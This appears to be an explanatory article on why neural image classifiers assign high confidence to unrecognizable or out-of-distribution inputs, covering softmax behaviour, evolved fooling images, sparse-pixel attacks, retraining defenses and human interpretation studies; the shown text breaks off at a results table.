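# Confident classification of unnatural inputs far from the training data

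## Classifiers, confidence and distance from the training data

A classifier is a function, fitted to examples, that takes an input and scores each of a fixed list of classes. The input might be a photograph or a sentence, and the classes might be the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers in use are neural networks. Along with a label, they output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as how sure the network is. The confidence is often close to 1 for inputs that look like nothing in the training data.

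The problem became widely known after *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented generated images that no person could recognize but that a well-known network labeled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Better networks still have this problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently give one of those labels to an airplane if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs.

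### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a typical classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers. A formula called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that with logits f₁ to f_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

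The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If three classes have logits 2, 0 and −1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76, so the confidence is 7.39/8.76, or 0.84. Multiplying all three logits by five leaves the ranking the same, but the exponentials of 10, 0 and −5 are about 22,026, 1 and 0.007, and the confidence rises to 0.99995. Anything that scales up the logits pushes the confidence toward 1.

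Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of −98, −100 and −101 again give the first class a probability of 0.84. A person might want to read three very low scores as "none of these", but the probabilities don't show that the scores were low.

Because the probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes, a three-class network can never have a confidence below one third, even when no class fits. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, call such a network closed-set because it has to choose from its list. They found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class, so a threshold on confidence would miss most of them. Networks with a separate yes-or-no output for each class have no such minimum confidence, since every output can be near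 zero at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the best answer a softmax can give to a meaningless input is a nearly even spread over the classes.

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes most deep networks as ending in a softmax over a closed list of the concepts they were trained on. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the dominant approach to detecting unfamiliar inputs computes a score from a trained classifier's outputs or internal features and flags inputs that score below a threshold.

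### What the training loss covers

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over all the training examples. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

In the example above, if the first class is correct, the loss is 0.17 with the original logits and about 0.00005 with the stretched ones. So the loss keeps falling after the label is right, and training tends to drive the logits apart on the training examples.

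The training loss is averaged only over the training set, so a picture of static outside that set adds nothing to it, whatever label the network assigns and however confidently. The network's output for static is a by-product of fitting the training images. It is not arbitrary, because the same weights that classify those images also process the static.

An obvious fix is to add an extra class containing examples of everything else. This extends the loss to more of the input space, but again only around the examples that somebody thought to include. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which are rather like cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

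Nguyen and colleagues explained their result by distinguishing discriminative models from generative ones. A discriminative model, such as an ordinary classifier, estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, but not how likely x itself is. It divides the input space into regions, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the region for "starfish" may be far larger than the part of it that pictures of starfish occupy. A generative model represents how the inputs are distributed. If it covers labels and inputs together, it gives p(x) as well as p(y|x), so one could discount a confident label whenever p(x) is low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this idea because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to large photographs.

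Generative models have since scaled very well, but the idea has held up less well than one might expect. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that some of these models assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to the data they learned from. Li and colleagues argue that part of the trouble would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose the training data come from a bell curve centered on 0, and the foreign data from an equally wide curve centered on 2. A perfect model of the training data assigns −3 a lower likelihood than 2, so −3 looks more suspicious. Yet the foreign source almost never produces −3 and very often produces values near 2. The probability that an input came from another source is therefore different from its improbability under the training distribution, because it also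 depends on what the other source is.

I think this weakens p(x) as a general detector more than it weakens the original suggestion.

 The two curves in the example overlap heavily, and an input of 50, far outside both, gets a tiny p(x) and a flag.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Discussions of this subject often group together very different kinds of input. The simplest is random noise, in which each pixel is set independently at random. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed noise to classifiers trained on the standard image sets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). They also tried real images that belonged to none of the classes.

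| Training set | Unfamiliar input | Mean confidence | Chance that a familiar image gets higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| MNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | Gray photographs | 87% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
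| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |

Spreading probability evenly over 100 classes would make the CIFAR-100 figures 1%. The last column shows that a random test image from the familiar set usually gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar image. So confidence carries some information about familiarity, even where the confidence figure itself is badly misleading.

To search for a fooling image, someone starts from noise or a blank image and changes it repeatedly to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class. The result is unrecognizable to people. A fooling image proves that a confident mistake exists, but it is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are, and random noise is better evidence of that.

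Multiplying an ordinary input x by a large number α gives a scaled input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that in ReLU networks, a very common type, the confidence approaches 1 as α grows, for almost every x. Image pixels normally lie between 0 and 1, so a photograph multiplied by a thousand is no longer a valid image, and the theorem does not directly cover the images a camera can produce.

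Noise can also fall outside the normal pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues drew each of the 784 pixels of a digit-sized image from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes about half of them negative. As a vector, such an input typically has length 28, the same as an entirely white image and much longer than a digit on a black background. High confidence on this noise therefore mixes the effects of its strange content and its length.

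Natural images of unknown classes are the most ordinary of the four, and the most likely to appear when people use a classifier. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of rocks that a network labels "baseball". Researchers call the appearance of new classes a semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the right label stays the same but the style changes, as when a cartoon cat replaces a photographed one. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, an average of over 60% of unfamiliar images also passed.

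They argue that confidence measures doubt about which known label applies, not whether the input is unfamiliar. An ordinary photograph showing objects from two ImageNet classes reasonably gets low confidence. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got confidence indistinguishable from that of familiar images.

Adversarial examples differ from all four. An attacker takes a real image that the classifier labels correctly and changes it slightly, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label without moving any pixel value by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The picture looks the same to a person. Here the classifier's output changes too much close to the data, whereas with noise or a scaled input the problem is its output far from the data.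 Hein and colleagues call the two problems related but different, and fixing one need not affect the other.

### Far in which sense?

Loosely speaking, an input is far from the training data if it is unlike every training example. This can mean that it is a large distance from them or that its content is unfamiliar, and one can be true without the other.

*Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) counts an input as far from the training data if it is more than a distance r from every known training example, and calls the region of such inputs "open space". The survey *Managing the unknown* (2023) defines a related measure, open space risk, as the fraction of the space a classifier assigns to known classes that lies in open space. A closed-set classifier has a high open space risk because it assigns every input to one of its known classes.

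The definition doesn't specify how to measure the distance. A photograph shifted slightly to one side can be far from the original when compared pixel by pixel, though its content is the same. Salehi and colleagues also note the opposite case, in which inputs close together in pixels are far apart in the features a network computes. Bendale and Boult concluded that one should measure open space in terms of the features.

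Feature distance can help detect unfamiliar inputs only if their features differ from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a detector based on feature distance scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it could tell cats from trucks without them.

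### The wide rule and the narrow rule

*Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, illustrates the issue with a simple number puzzle. Arbital is a website devoted partly to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In the puzzle, someone has a rule in mind and answers questions about it. The task is to work out the rule, given that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit it and 4, 14 and 28 do not.

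"All odd numbers" is a very simple rule that fits every answer, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with the four positive examples (3, 5, 13 and 19) except being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower, and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still, though slightly more complex. The narrowest possible rule accepts only the four examples, but it is just a list and would never classify a new number as positive. A conservative concept is a compromise, a simple rule that covers the positive examples and as little else as possible.

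The open space measure can be calculated for each rule over the whole numbers from 1 to 100, counting a number as near the data if it is within 1 of a positive example. The odd-number rule accepts 50 numbers, of which 46 (92%) are in open space. The rule for primes between 3 and 19 accepts seven numbers, of which three (43%) are in open space, and the bare list accepts none in open space. If the range is extended to 1,000, the share for the odd-number rule rises to 99%, while the share for the prime rule stays at 43%.

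More negative examples would help only to a limited extent. The puzzle's three negative examples are all even, so they don't rule out strange odd numbers. Adding "−1: no" would exclude the negative number but not 9⁹⁹⁹.

For a classifier, the counterpart of a rule is an acceptance region, the set of inputs that get a certain label with confidence above some threshold, say 90%. A wide rule's region extends far beyond the training examples, while a narrow rule's region stays close around them because confidence drops in every direction. Cross-entropy loss doesn't favor either rule, since both can fit the training examples equally well and the loss doesn't penalize a label for covering more space. Which rule the classifier learns depends on the architecture and the biases of the training procedure. Arbital's article predicts a wide rule by default, and warns of an AI that searches for whatever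 fits its learned concept. Does ordinary training actually produce wide rules or narrow ones?

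## Images evolved to fool a classifier

One way to gauge how broad a learned rule is is to search for inputs that satisfy it and see whether they resemble the training examples. Nguyen and colleagues did this with two image classifiers in December 2014. They hoped that images with very high scores would be recognizable pictures of the classes, and weren't trying to fool the networks, but most of the images were static and abstract patterns.

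One of the classifiers was AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Its top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, which was close to the best error rate among widely available networks at the time. The other was LeNet, a small network that classifies MNIST digits, with an error rate of 0.94%.

### How the search works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, changes them at random and retains the changed versions that score best. Here the candidates were images, and the score (or "fitness") was the probability that the classifier assigned to a class. The search needs only these probabilities, not the network's weights.

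Running a separate search for each of 1,000 classes would be slow, so Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for all of them at once. It keeps an archive with one slot per class, and each slot holds that class's champion, the image with the highest probability so far. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Copy it and make random changes to the copy.
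3. Run the copy through the classifier to get a probability for every class.
4. Put the copy in the slot of any class for which it beats the champion.

A modified version of the champion image for "starfish" can replace the champion for "baseball". Searching for one class at a time gave the same results but required more computation.

The way the algorithm stores an image determines what counts as a random change. Direct encoding stores every pixel value separately, which takes 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for a color image of 256 by 256 pixels. The values start as uniform random noise. Each value initially has a 10% chance of changing in each generation, or batch of changed copies, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. Because each pixel changes independently of its neighbors, the images keep looking like television static.

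The alternative was to store a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that draws the image. It takes a pixel's position (x, y) and outputs a color, so running it at every position produces the whole picture. Its units apply functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve has the same height at equal distances on either side of its center, so passing x through one makes the picture symmetrical from left to right. Passing y through a sine makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom. Mutations alter the CPPN's connections, weights and functions, and a single mutation can change the entire image. Each CPPN starts with no hidden units and gains them over time, so simple patterns come first.

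There was good reason to expect recognizable pictures from CPPNs, because they can draw things that both people and classifiers recognize. On the website PicBreeder, people had evolved CPPN images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. Some of the results look like real objects, and an ImageNet network often gave them labels related to the names their breeders had chosen.

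The third method, gradient ascent, uses the network's weights, unlike the first two. It computes how the probability of a chosen class would change with each pixel value, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise.

### What the search found

On MNIST, every run of direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognizable images that the classifier labeled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN images reached the same confidence about as quickly. They contained more strokes, and images labeled 1 tended to have vertical bars, while those labeled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

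Nguyen and colleagues wondered whether LeNet was easy to fool because it had learned from only 60,000 images. AlexNet had learned from over 20 times as many, and directly encoded images, which look like static, were less effective at fooling it. After 20,000 generations, the best images for each of the 1,000 classes had a median confidence of only 21.59%, although 45 classes had images with 99% or more. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many exceeded 99.99%. Gradient ascent also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognizable images. A penalty that pulled the pixels toward the average image made the results more recognizable and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

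The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real validation photographs as 60.3%, or 86.7% for those it labeled correctly. A typical CPPN champion therefore scored about as high as a typical correctly labeled photograph. This comparison favors the champions, because each is the best result of a long search, while the photographs were not chosen for their scores.

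The images were very diverse. Within one run, closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard or three kinds of toy dog, often shared a design, but another run produced a different design for the same classes. AlexNet evidently assigns high confidence to many different designs for a single class. People who are told the label can often see some connection between it and the image, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

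Many CPPN images repeat one motif. To test whether the repetition raised the classifier's confidence or was just a tendency of CPPNs, Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies by hand. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. Real objects rarely have dozens of identical parts spread across the whole picture, so a network that had learned their overall structure should be less confident about such images. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that AlexNet relies more on small and medium-sized features than on how they fit together.

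### Later classifiers and simpler searches

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, tested whether the problem persists in better networks than AlexNet, which is long obsolete. They first repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and got medians close to the original ones. They then ran the searches on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. They also gave the searches more queries (images tried per class).

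| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, original budget | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| Sparse pixels | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The figures are median confidences over the 1,000 classes. AlexNet seemed fairly resistant to static in 2014, but in the direct-encoding rows its median rises from 26% to almost 100% with about six times as many queries and a larger population. The original search had stopped too early, which shows that a failed search is weak evidence that fooling images don't exist.

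The transformer was the easiest to fool with static, despite its strong performance on ordinary photographs. Even with the original budget, direct encoding reached a median of 95% on it. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with either of the older searches, but it was still far from robust. These designs date from 2015 and 2020, so the replication covers years of progress in image classification but not the newest models.

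The last row of the table is a new method, SPOOF, which uses a very simple search with no population or archive. It starts with a black image and repeatedly picks one pixel and one color channel at random and sets that channel to a random value. It keeps the change if the probability of the target class rises and undoes it otherwise. For AlexNet, the search for all 1,000 classes took about 12 minutes on Nvidia H200 chips. The final images are almost entirely black, with between 1% and 4% of the pixels changed. Mean confidence was 99% on the transformer but only 75% on AlexNet. The AlexNet median was 97%, so a sizable minority of classes must have ended up with low scores.

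Changing five pixels can be enough to fool a classifier if the image is small. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, started from single-color images and searched for a few pixels to alter. One of their networks, trained on CIFAR-10, gave a plain black image a 0% probability of being an airplane, and a 99% probability after they changed five of its 1,024 pixels.

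Some arithmetic makes this less mysterious. Take a linear classifier with two classes, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values, and let δᵢ be the weight of pixel i for class 1 minus its weight for class 2. The probability of class 1 is at least M exactly when

δ₁z₁ + δ₂z₂ + … ≥ ln(M / (1 − M)),

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the pixel values. In a black image they are all zero. Setting k pixels to the maximum value R adds R times the sum of their δ's, so the best choice is the k pixels with the largest positive δ's. For 90% confidence the right-hand side is only 2.2, and for 99% it is 4.6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, five pixels with an average δ of 0.92 are enough for 99%. The condition contains nothing about whether the image looks like an example of the class. Kumano and colleagues also derived sufficient conditions for a network with one hidden layer and for another simple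 nonlinear model.

The search failed for some combinations. It found no blue image with up to 125 altered pixels that one CIFAR-10 network gave any confidence of being a car. Using the network's internal features to guide the search, and letting it alter more pixels, did produce blue images that the network labeled as cars. On ImageNet, where five pixels are 0.01% of the image, almost all attempts on ResNet-50 failed. A longer search with ten pixels produced a gray image that was labeled "centipede" with 91% confidence.

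The failures were especially consistent for dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2014, as a band of low scores across classes 157 to 286. They suggested that ImageNet has so many pictures of dogs and cats that the network overfits less on them, in which case larger datasets should make fooling harder. They also suggested that similar classes compete in the softmax. If an image gives ten dog breeds equally high logits, none of the ten can get more than 10%, however doglike the image is. Kumano and colleagues favored this second explanation. It is consistent with the band appearing again with a different network and a very different kind of image, although both networks were also trained on the extra dog and cat pictures. If it is right, low scores for individual breeds don't show that the network classifies the image as something other than a dog, since the breeds'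 combined probability may still be high.

### Transfer between networks

A fooling image might depend on quirks of one network's weights. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved CPPN images on one and showed them to the other. The two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images when trained on ImageNet and 46.0% when trained on MNIST, compared with 0.1% and 10% expected from guessing. Both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for 6.1% and 27.3% of the images, respectively. When the labels matched, the network used to evolve the images nearly always gave the higher confidence.

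Labels matched less often between different architectures. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, and GoogLeNet gave it to 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. Both rates are still around 200 times what guessing would produce. So the images contain some patterns that affect separately trained networks in the same way, and some details that only work on one network.

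Some sparse images also fool more than one network. Of the five-pixel images that fooled Kumano and colleagues' ResNet50 with at least 90% confidence, 45% also fooled a second network, VGG16. Only 9% of the images made for VGG16 fooled ResNet50, which was the harder network to fool.

Averaging several networks might prevent fooling if a fooling image is partly specific to one network. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, using the mean of the three probabilities as the score. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with a mean of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. A mean of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, so high scores from two networks could not make up for a very low score from the third. The median was lower than for AlexNet alone, so the ensemble probably made the search harder.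 But CaffeNet is only a slight variation on AlexNet, so this is a weaker test of diversity than three distinct architectures would be.

*Capture the Bot* (2020) aims to use this effect to build puzzles that people can solve but automated programs cannot. It describes unrecognizable images that fool many ImageNet networks at once and also fool networks that were not used in the search for the images.

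### Retraining with a class for fooling images

Another defense is to train a network on images that fool classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues added CPPN images to the training set under a new "fooling image" label, trained a new network, and ran the evolutionary search again on that network. Half of the added images came from the end of a search and half from its first generation.

On MNIST this did not help. Each network learned to recognize the old fooling images, but evolution still produced new ones that fooled it. The new class began with 6,000 images, about as many as each digit has, and grew by 1,000 in each round. Median confidence in newly evolved images went from 99.99% on the original network to 97.42% on the second. It dropped to 72.52% on the fourth network and 76.13% on the seventh but recovered immediately both times. On the fifteenth it was 99.15%, even though fooling images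 by then made up almost a quarter of the training set.

On ImageNet, by contrast, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The new class contained 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of images in an ordinary class. This imbalance mattered, since retraining without it did not prevent fooling.

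Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. Photographs have textures and lighting that smooth CPPN patterns lack, whereas a digit is only a few strokes on a plain background. To check what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, they showed it 70 recognizable pictures from PicBreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never seen pictures like them. So the class had come to cover images drawn by CPPNs, whether or not they were recognizable.

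This supports the explanation but also shows that the protection was narrow, since the network had learned to spot one image generator's style. The explanation remains a guess because the two experiments also differed in the network, the number of classes and the share of fooling images, and nobody varied these one at a time. The ImageNet search also had the same budget as before. Given how much a bigger budget later achieved with direct encoding, a median of 11.7% might mean that fooling had become slower rather than impossible.

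Kumano and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with sparse images on a black background. Each retrained network recognized all the sparse images held back for testing, with no loss of accuracy on photographs. New searches still succeeded, but the success rate went from 99% on the original network to 62%, 89%, 35% and finally 19% on the retrained networks. When they switched the background to white, however, 99% of the attempts on the final network succeeded.

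Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with 10,000 training images for each kind of attack. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct encoding, extended | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| Sparse pixels | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

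Only ResNet-50 with direct encoding shows a drop comparable to the large one in 2014. Retraining against CPPN images did little for AlexNet. The sparse-pixel search had three times as many queries after retraining, so those rows show that fooling was still possible, but not that it was as easy as before.

The results are consistent with those of 2014, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer. A final layer can't separate two images if the layers below turn them into the same features. Kumano and colleagues had seen signs of this near the end of a CIFAR-10 network, where the features of sparse "airplane" images lay close to those of real airplanes. Retraining only the final layer takes less compute but usually isn't enough. Training the whole network on fooling images, as Nguyen and colleagues did, can change the features.

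Training on adversarial examples, the slightly altered real images described earlier, does not solve the problem either. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) examined what was then the most successful network trained this way. They easily made unrecognizable images that it labeled as digits with high certainty.

### How much space does a class take up?

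Nguyen and colleagues hypothesized that discriminative models give each class far more space than its training examples occupy. If so, an image can be far from the boundary with any other class and also far from every training example.

In a space with many dimensions, the examples of a class may fill only a tiny fraction of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If the examples of a digit spanned half the width of its region along each of the 784 pixel directions, they would fill (1/2)⁷⁸⁴ of the region, or about 1 part in 10²³⁶.

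The hypothesis is almost certainly true in one sense, because a closed-set classifier must label every possible image, and recognizable photographs are a tiny fraction of them. But this doesn't explain why the strange images get confident labels. A classifier could divide up the whole space and still give almost even probabilities everywhere except near its training examples. To explain the high confidence, one must also assume that the gap between the largest logit and the others grows as an image moves away from the decision boundary, which the evolution experiments didn't measure.

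The evolved images provide some support for large confident regions. The champions were very diverse, even for a single class, which suggests that confident areas are spread widely through the space of images. They could instead have been nearly the same image for all classes, located where many class boundaries meet, so that an imperceptible change would switch the label.

The experiments can't show how large those areas are. With the original settings, the CPPN search tried about two million images to find 1,000 champions, and a search that follows rising scores can find a very small target. Gupta and colleagues take the ease of fooling ViT-B/16 as a sign that confident solutions are abundant in noise. They may be right, but such a search can also succeed quickly when solutions are rare, as long as scores rise steadily toward them.

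Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, came closer to measuring the regions themselves. Their method rests on a fact about intersections. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost certainly miss another line but will hit a plane. In general, two flat objects placed at random will meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. So one can probe a region of unknown dimension with random flat slices:

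1. Take a random slice with d dimensions through a training image of some other class.
2. Use gradient methods to search within the slice for a point that gets the target label with high confidence.
3. Find the smallest d at which the search reliably reaches 50%, and subtract it from the dimension of the whole space.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. For a network with over 90% accuracy, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach every class's region, so each region had an effective dimension above 3,000, meaning that it extends in nearly every direction. The photographs are estimated to vary in relatively few directions.

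This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, with two reservations. First, a region can extend in every dimension and still have little volume, as a very thin slab does. Second, the searches began at real photographs, so some may have ended at adversarial examples close to where they started, although Fort and colleagues saw no effect when they used other kinds of starting points.

They also found that improving a network usually makes the regions larger. The regions' effective dimension rose with more training images, wider networks and greater robustness to noise and other corruptions. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which learn nothing general, had smaller regions. The effect of adding training images counts against the suggestion that larger datasets would make networks harder to fool. The larger regions make sense, because a classifier that recognizes new photographs has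 to extend its labels beyond the examples it has seen, and training does little to limit them to photographs. Ensembles were the exception, since averaging more networks improved accuracy but shrank the regions. A point gets a high average score only if most of the networks score it highly, and their regions overlap only in part.

Wang, Wang and colleagues later tested the suggestion that generative models would be harder to fool. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), they trained a separate generative model for each class. Each model generates the closest match it can to the input image, and the classifier picks the class whose model came closest. The researchers report good resistance to unfamiliar inputs and competitive accuracy on ordinary ones.

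Schott and colleagues, who also trained one generative model per digit, noticed that softmax can give a class high probability even when an image is far from the data and extremely unlikely under every class. This happens because softmax discards the overall level of the likelihoods. If two classes give likelihoods of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and e⁻¹¹⁰, both are negligible, yet the first gets a probability of 0.99995. To fix this, Schott and colleagues added a small constant η to each likelihood before dividing by the total. With η = e⁻²⁰, which is much larger than either likelihood, each class gets almost exactly 0.5. They also tried the change on ordinary convolutional networks, where it did not help with unrecognizable images.

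## Which features produce the confident labels

Something in a fooling image's pixels raises one logit far above the rest, even though a person may recognize nothing in the image. When Nguyen and colleagues erased repeated motifs from evolved images, confidence often fell, so small patterns evidently account for part of the high confidence. Other researchers have deleted most of a real photograph to see which parts preserve its label, or asked people what they see in images that fool networks.

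### Why part of an object can be enough

Suppose a network has to tell horses from zebras, and ten features of a typical horse photograph each add 1 to the gap between the two logits. They might include a plain brown coat, the shape of the head and a green field. With all ten present, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. An image with any five of them has a gap of 5, and the confidence is still 0.993.

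The training loss doesn't make the network require all ten features at once. It would penalize the network for labeling an image "horse" based on only some of them if the training set had images with those features but a different label, and a collection of animal photographs contains few of those. The loss also doesn't favor the head over the field if both separate the classes equally well.

Real networks are more complicated than a sum of ten features, but they can rely on even fewer. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) describe an experiment in which each CIFAR-10 photograph contained one pixel that indicated its class. Networks trained on these photographs learned to classify them by that pixel alone.

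Useful features can also be ones that people don't notice. An essay on adversarial examples, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, gives an example. Slight changes to photographs of birds can make a network label them bicycles, and slight changes to photographs of bicycles can make it label them birds. A new network trained only on these changed images, with the seemingly wrong labels, does well on ordinary photographs of both. The slight changes must therefore contain patterns that real bicycles and birds also have.

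### Photographs with most of the pixels removed

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a photograph that a network still gives the same label. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the network's probability for the class stays above a threshold when every other pixel is set to the dataset's average value.

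The search for a small sufficient set starts with the whole photograph. It tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, permanently masks the one whose masking lowers the confidence least, and repeats this until no pixels are left. The pixels masked last matter most, so the sufficient set is the smallest group of these that reaches the confidence threshold. This takes about half a million runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels. ImageNet photographs are much larger, so for them the search uses gradients to rank the pixels and masks many at a time.

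When the networks labeled a CIFAR-10 image with at least 99% confidence, less than 5% of its pixels (about 50) was enough, on average, to keep their confidence that high. Carter and colleagues then kept only the top 5% of pixels in every test image. One network, ResNet18, classified 94.8% of these sparse images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the complete ones, and was slightly more confident on the sparse images on average. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing.

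Four people who tried to classify sparse images of this kind got 19.2% right, compared with around 94% for people classifying complete CIFAR-10 images. Color may have helped the four classify some of the sparse images, since a patch of blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network reached 90% confidence with an average of 9% of an image's pixels. Many of these pixels lay near the edges of the photograph, away from the main object. In a photograph of a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light they were pixels of sky.

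All these pixels come from real photographs, but an image that is 95% blank is still very unlike the training data. The search also tends to remove pixels that count against the label, which may be why confidence rose. The result therefore resembles a fooling image built from real pixels, and it doesn't prove that the network ignores the pizza when it is present. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), sufficient subsets can leave out other important features. Keeping the label is also easier than keeping the confidence. The search in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) looks for minimal pixel sets that preserve the label, and some of these sets leave the network with very low confidence.

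Carter and colleagues checked whether the sparse pixels carry real information by training new networks on them alone. The new ResNet18 networks reached 95.0% accuracy on equally sparse test images. However, the first network's output on the complete image determined which pixels were kept, so their positions may reveal the label it assigned. Random subsets avoid this problem, and networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 51%. A few dozen scattered pixels therefore do carry a lot of information about the class, though perhaps less than the 95% suggests.

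Different networks rely on different pixels. A second ResNet18, trained the same way, classified only 25.8% of the first network's sparse images correctly. Averaging several networks made the sufficient subsets larger, presumably because an image has to contain enough evidence for several networks at once. Blanking out a random 20% of the pixels in training and testing also made the subsets larger. This masking lowered accuracy on ordinary images by one or two percentage points, but raised it on blurred and otherwise corrupted images by about six.

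### What people make of fooling images

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned whether fooling images are meaningless to people. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. Most of their experiments on fooling images used 48 of the CPPN images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved on AlexNet, and each had around 200 participants.

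People picked AlexNet's label over a random one from the other images 74% of the time. They also picked it more often than chance when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob labeled "bagel". The results hardly changed when Zhou and Firestone dropped the story about the machine and asked "What is this?"

Dujmović and colleagues reanalyzed these data and ran new experiments. The first four rows of the table come from the original study and the last three from theirs.

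| Images | Options | Chance | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPPN images | AlexNet's label and a random one | 50% | 74% |
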